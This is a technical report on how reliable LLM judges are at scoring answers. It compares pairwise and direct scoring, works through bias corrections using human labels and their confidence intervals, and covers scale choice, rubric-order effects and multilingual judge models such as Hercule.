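Fable 5 was only slightly more accurate when it compared two proposals than when it scored each one separately. More reasoning helped much more, raising the share of pairs in which it favored the right proposal from 48% to 60% in comparisons and from 46% to 58% in separate scoring. The separate scores ran from 1 to 5 with two decimal places, which left less room for ties than whole numbers do. None of the other models that Baig and colleagues tested at several levels of reasoning improved in both formats.

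The order of the proposals affected these models too. Swapping them changed the probability a model gave to a proposal by up to 25 percentage points. The models whose probabilities changed most also tended to be less accurate, even after the researchers averaged the probabilities from both orders, because averaging removes the advantage of one position but doesn't help a model that can't tell which proposal is better.

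When both proposals answered the same question, the judges gave it weight that they should not have, as they did with an assertive tone. The researchers and the models had the same instructions, which said not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question. Even so, the question seemed to drive the models' explanations in 42% of these pairs, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, although there were only 18 such pairs.

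The human preferences are also uncertain. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs, and the 77% applies to pairs selected for a clear preference. In the first round, they had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A low score on this test may therefore partly reflect disagreement about what makes a good proposal. But there is no sign that a judge that couldn't score the proposals well did well when comparing them.

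### Each failure in each format

The table shows how each failure changes when a developer replaces direct scoring with comparison. The entries on constant generosity and on differences between languages follow from arithmetic, since a bias that affects both answers equally cancels out when they are compared. Most of the other entries come from experiments.

| Failure | Direct scoring | Pairwise comparison |
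|---|---|---|
| Equal generosity to every answer | Raises all scores, but keeps their order below the top of the scale | Has no effect on which answer wins |
| Top marks for unequal answers | Hides the differences between them | Separates them, but sometimes in the wrong order, as in Bengali |
| Missed hallucinations | Let false answers pass and raise averages | Can make a false answer win, and the verdict gives no sign of it |
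| Similar scores for separate qualities | Show up when people score the same answers | Disappear from view if the judge gives one overall verdict |
| Missed grammatical errors | Raise language scores, most of all in Odia | Probably remain, but no experiment has isolated them |
| More generous scores in some languages | Make a shared threshold unfair | Cancel if both answers are in the same language |
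| Two bad answers | Can both receive low scores, if the judge notices the faults | Usually produce a winner, in 87% of hallucinated pairs |
| Irrelevant changes of style | Flipped about 9% of preferences | Flipped about 35% of preferences |
| Effect of answer order | Does not arise | Gave contradictory verdicts in 24% to 45% of search pairs |
| Bias towards the judge's own answers | Can raise their scores | Remains, and moved GPT-4 up 1.4 places on average |
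| Preferences that form a cycle | Cannot arise | Occurred in 8% to 11% of cases for two Llama-3 models |

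## Correcting direct scores

A developer who needs an absolute score can't avoid inflation by switching to pairwise comparison. They can instead measure the judge's errors on answers that people have also graded and correct for them, or change how the judge produces its scores. The second option needs no human grades, but it can't show how far the scores are from people's.

### Estimating error rates from human labels

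Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, run the misclassification formula backwards. If a developer knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity and the share of answers it passed, the true share of good answers follows:

estimated true share = (share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. To use it on a judge, people label a sample of answers as good or bad, and the judge marks the same answers. The judge in the earlier example had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and it passed 42% of a weak system's answers. The correction gives

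(0.42 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.20

which is the true share.

The corrected figure is less precise than the raw one, because the two error rates are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give its variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the share the judge passed out of n answers, θ is the corrected share, q₀ is the specificity, estimated from m₀ bad answers, and q₁ is the sensitivity, estimated from m₁ good ones. Suppose the judge marks 1,000 answers and people label 100 good and 100 bad ones. The raw 42% has a 95% margin of error of three points, so it looks precise but is wrong. The corrected 20% has a margin of about 13 points. (Lee and colleagues also make a small-sample adjustment, which this calculation leaves out.)

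In one reported case, about 200 labels narrow the whole interval to less than ten points. The judge in that case passes 30% of the answers, so the corrected share is zero, and about half the interval is cut off because a share can't be negative. Most developers should expect a wider interval from 200 labels.

Dividing the labels unevenly helps a little. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten answers of each kind to get rough error rates, then labelling more of whichever kind adds more uncertainty. In the example, this gives 141 bad answers and 59 good ones, and cuts the margin to just under 12 points. But nobody knows which answers are bad until they are labelled. If only 7.5% are bad, as in the study of comments on student programs, finding 141 would mean labelling nearly 1,900 answers.

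With a weak judge, it can be better to use human labels alone. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen answers from the system and found 20% good, the margin of error would be about 5.5 points, less than half the margin for the corrected judge. Lee and colleagues calculated that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity is worth using only if both are above about 0.85. At 0.9, the corrected judge is more precise than human labels alone only when between 17% and 83% of the answers are good, even with an unlimited number of judged answers.

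On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbot answers, none of the seven judges tested met the condition, but Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Using a judge has another advantage, though, because a developer can reuse the same 200 labels to correct its scores for many systems, whereas a purely human evaluation needs new labels for each one.

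On Chatbot Arena, Lee and colleagues used 10% of the human votes to correct GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts and the other 90% to check the result. The correction reduced the bias for all six chatbots. Its 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. The verdicts came from comparisons, not direct scores, but the arithmetic is the same for any verdict with two outcomes.

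The method extends from two error rates to scales with more levels. For each correct score, the developer estimates how often the judge gives every possible score. In a simulation with six levels, 1,000 items and 200 labels, 250 items deserved a "weak accept". The simulated judge gave that score to 312. The correction brought the estimate to 265 but made it about five times as uncertain. A six-level scale has 30 separate error rates to estimate, so Lee and colleagues suggest merging levels that rarely occur.

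### When the labelled answers differ from the new ones

Developers often label answers from one system and then apply the correction to another. Lee and colleagues' method still works if the new system has a different share of good answers, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

A simpler correction doesn't have this property. The developer measures how much higher the judge's average is than people's on the labelled answers, then subtracts the difference from every later average. Suppose half the labelled answers are good and the judge passes 60% of all of them. The developer then subtracts ten points from later scores. For the weak system, that lowers the score from 42% to 32%, but the true figure is 20%. Prediction-powered inference, a widely used statistical method, makes the same kind of adjustment. It can give narrower intervals when the labelled and new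 answers have the same mix of good and bad.

Inverting the formula fails when the judge's error rates change. Suppose the new system writes so fluently that the judge's specificity drops from 0.7 to 0.4. If 20% of the system's answers are good, the judge passes 66% of them all, and a developer who still assumes a specificity of 0.7 will get a corrected estimate of 60%.

PARIKSHA suggests that changes this large happen, since its judge passed most hallucinated answers when the language was good but only about a quarter when the language was bad. Correcting both groups with a single specificity would make systems that write well look better than they are and systems that write badly look worse.

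Lee and colleagues suggest grouping answers by a feature that affects the judge's scores, such as length, and correcting each group separately. The developer needs enough human labels in every group and has to know which features matter. The method also treats the human labels as correct, although the people in PARIKSHA often disagreed about individual answers.

### Using systems that people have already graded

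Jain and colleagues correct many judges at once by using models that people have already graded. In their study of comments on student programs, 14 judges each evaluated 14 models, which gave 196 pass rates. The misclassification formula expresses these rates in terms of 42 unknowns: each model's true share of valid comments, and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. They search for the values that best fit the pass rates while staying close to the human results for the models people graded.

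Without human labels, the search mostly reproduced the judges' leniency, and its largest error was 15.8 percentage points. Labels for one model reduced the error to about that of the best voting rule, which rejected a comment if at least four of the 14 judges did. That rule's largest error was 2.8 points. With labels for five models, the search's error fell to 1.2 points.

The 1.2-point error is less impressive than it looks. People had graded only six models, and Jain and colleagues used five for the correction, which left one to test it on. The "largest" error is therefore the error on a single model, averaged over the six ways of choosing it. Guessing that the sixth model would match the average of the other five would have been off by only 2.3 points (this report's own calculation), because five of the six models had similar shares of valid comments, between 92.8% and 95.4%. The correction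 roughly halves that error.

Jain and colleagues' method also took a lot of labelling. They estimate that grading the comments of five models took 200 person-hours. Like the simpler method, theirs assumes that each judge has the same error rates for every system, and they tested it on only one task.

### Averaging the scores a judge might give

A developer without human labels can still get more information from the judge by recording the probability-weighted average score, which Wang and colleagues tested, instead of the most likely score.

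The table shows an invented example with two answers that would both receive a 5.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a 3 | 0% | 15% |
| Probability of a 4 | 10% | 40% |
| Probability of a 5 | 90% | 45% |
| Most likely score | 5 | 5 |
| Weighted average | 4.90 | 4.30 |

The judge had more doubts about answer B, but they disappear when the developer records only the 5.

In 92 of the 120 settings that Wang and colleagues tested, using the probability-weighted average of a judge's possible scores identified the better answer more often than using the most likely score. Most of the difference came from pairs of answers whose most likely scores tied. When those scores differed, they were about as accurate as the averages.

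Asking for a written explanation before the score removes much of this benefit, because the judge then puts nearly all its probability on one score. GPT-4o's possible scores on RewardBench had an average standard deviation of 3.9% of the scale with an explanation and 10.3% without one. For Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the explanation raised accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3% with weighted averages, but only from 69.6% to 72.2% with single scores.

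These were brief explanations by older models, so the result may not apply to models that reason at length. In the test on AI safety proposals, more reasoning made the best judge considerably more accurate. Some companies don't let developers see a model's probabilities. Developers can approximate them by asking for the score several times and averaging the results, but this costs more.

A weighted average can't exceed the top mark, so averaging lowers some scores that would otherwise reach that mark. But the average may still be far above the score people would give. Wang and colleagues tested only whether the better of two answers scored higher, so their results don't show whether averaging reduces inflation.

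### Choosing a scale

The scoring scale affects how closely a judge's scores match people's. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items on three scales, all of which allowed decimals. They compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average using the intraclass correlation, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if one group's scores are consistently higher than the other's.

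| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

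Agreement was highest on the 0 to 5 scale, both overall and on four of the six datasets. Its overall lead over the 0 to 100 scale is small, though, and each dataset contributed only 25 items. The 0 to 10 scale had the lowest agreement overall but the highest for chatbot answers.

The low result for the scale from 0 to 10 may reflect how people use that scale as much as how judges do, because the students changed scales too. The six men agreed with each other less on 0 to 10 (0.836) than on 0 to 5 (0.904), while the six women agreed almost equally on both. The models agreed with each other slightly better on 0 to 10 than on the other scales.

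The type of task affected agreement much more than the scale did. The high overall agreement comes mainly from tasks with clearer answers, and agreement on summaries and chatbot answers was much lower on every scale. Li and colleagues therefore recommend reporting agreement separately for each benchmark.

A developer also shouldn't switch scales partway through a project and convert the old scores to the new scale. Li and colleagues converted each model's scores on the three scales to a common range. Each model's converted scores agreed closely across the scales for sentence similarity, but much less for chatbot answers, where agreement averaged 0.74.

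### Changing the order of the rubric

Reversing the order of a rubric can change a judge's scores, as the experiment with GPT-4o showed. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) explains this as a form of position bias. A judge that chooses among a rubric's five descriptions is answering a multiple-choice question, and it may favour an option because of its place in the list.

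One study tested six open models with the same five-point rubric in ten different orders, so that every score appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the last 16.8% of the time and the first 27.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference.

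The bias can therefore raise or lower scores depending on the judge. Most rubrics list the lowest score first, which would push Gemma's scores up and GPT-OSS-20B's down. Telling the judges to ignore the order of the scores made almost no difference. Adding a worked example for each end of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

When a judge scores several qualities in one call, their order also affects the scores. Moving a quality to a different place in the list changed its average score by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Scoring each quality in a separate call avoids this.

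The remedy is to score each answer several times with the rubric in different orders and average the results. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Averaging over balanced orders significantly improved the correlation with human scores in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by up to 0.083, compared with using one order ten times. For judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement and five gave about 85%.

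Averaging over orders also changed which of four answers ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. Ties probably explain part of this change, which Xu and colleagues attribute to rubric order. A judge that uses one fixed order gives nearly the same whole number every time, so several answers can share the top score. Averaging over ten orders usually separates them. This would also explain why the top answer changed often even for GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no position bias.

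### Training a judge for several languages

Another option is to train a model specifically to judge. *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes the CIA suite, which includes a set of such judges called Hercule for Bengali, German, French, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu. Each is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on 100,000 machine-translated examples. Good reference answers are scarce in many languages, so Hercule receives the rubric and reference answer in English, and the question and the answer being scored in the original language.

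On a test with 500 prompts in each language, Hercule's scores had an average kappa of 0.73 with the reference scores, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.56 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. This version of kappa measures agreement and gives partial credit for near misses. The reference scores may favour Hercule because GPT-4o wrote each test answer to deserve a particular score, which the researchers then checked, and Hercule's training data contained answers made in a similar way.

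A smaller test used ordinary answers from three models, and three native speakers scored each answer. The table gives each judge's correlation with the average human score.

| Judge | Bengali | Hindi | Telugu | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hercule | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

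Hercule did best in three of the four languages, although it is about a fiftieth the size of the Llama model in the table. In Hindi, GPT-4o and the Llama model did better. With only 100 prompts per language and modest agreement among the native speakers, the smaller differences may be due to chance. All the competing judges are from 2024, so these results don't show whether a small trained judge would still beat the best general models.

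Much of Hercule's accuracy depends on the reference answer. A version trained without one had an average kappa of about 0.66. Accuracy also depended on the training language. The same base model, trained only on the English examples, averaged 0.50 and scored 0.08 in Hindi, while a judge trained on any one of the six languages averaged at least 0.68 across all six.

Even after training, when the judge's score was wrong, it was usually too high. On difficult reasoning questions, the judge sometimes generated its own solution instead of using the reference answer, and that solution was often wrong in the low-resource languages.

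### Errors that no rescaling can recover

All corrections to scores can use only the information in the judge's output. Suppose a judge gives 100 answers a 5, and 40 of them contain a false statement that the judge missed. A developer can lower every 5 to a 4 or a 3, but any formula that takes only the score as input will still give those 40 answers the same score as the other 60.

Lee and colleagues' estimator gives no result for a judge that passes every answer. Such a judge has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so the estimated share of good answers is 0 divided by 0. The judge's pass rate is 100% whether all of the answers are good or none are.

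A judge that misses most errors is nearly as hard to correct. In the earlier example on student programs, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, which makes the denominator 0.21. An error of one percentage point in the share passed therefore becomes an error of nearly five points in the corrected share.

Even an accurate correction fixes only the average. In the example at the start of this section, the judge passed 42 of every 100 answers, 18 good and 24 bad. The correction shows that only 20 of the 100 are good, but not which of the 42 to reject, so a filter that relies on this judge would still pass more bad answers than good ones.

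A weighted average can reveal an error only if the error made the judge less certain of a high score. If the judge is as certain of a high score for a false answer as for a true one, both answers will get the same average. Finding the error then requires either a person or additional information for the judge, such as a correct reference answer or a source to check claims against.

### What to report with a judge's average

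A judge's average is much more useful if the report also includes the human check behind it. For the example above, a developer could write:

*The judge passed 42% of 1,000 answers. People also labelled 200 answers, 100 good and 100 bad. The judge passed 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. The corrected share of good answers is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 33%.*

The report should also state which systems produced the labelled answers and in which languages, since the correction may not apply to others. If the judge gives scores instead of passing or failing answers, readers need the human average for the same answers and the share of answers the judge gave the top mark. An average of 4.6 out of 5 could come from a judge that uses the whole scale or from one that gives almost everything a 5.

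An overall average should come with separate results for each language, task and quality. In PARIKSHA, for example, the judge's scores were inflated about three times as much in Odia as in Telugu.

Readers also need the exact version of the judge, the full prompt, the scale and the order of the rubric, because changing any of these can change the scores. The report should state whether the judge wrote an explanation before scoring and whether the score is a single number or an average. If nobody has compared the judge's scores with human judgments, the report should state this and use the scores only to compare systems that the same judge scored with the same prompt. Even those comparisons can be wrong if the judge misses more errors in one system's answers than in another's.
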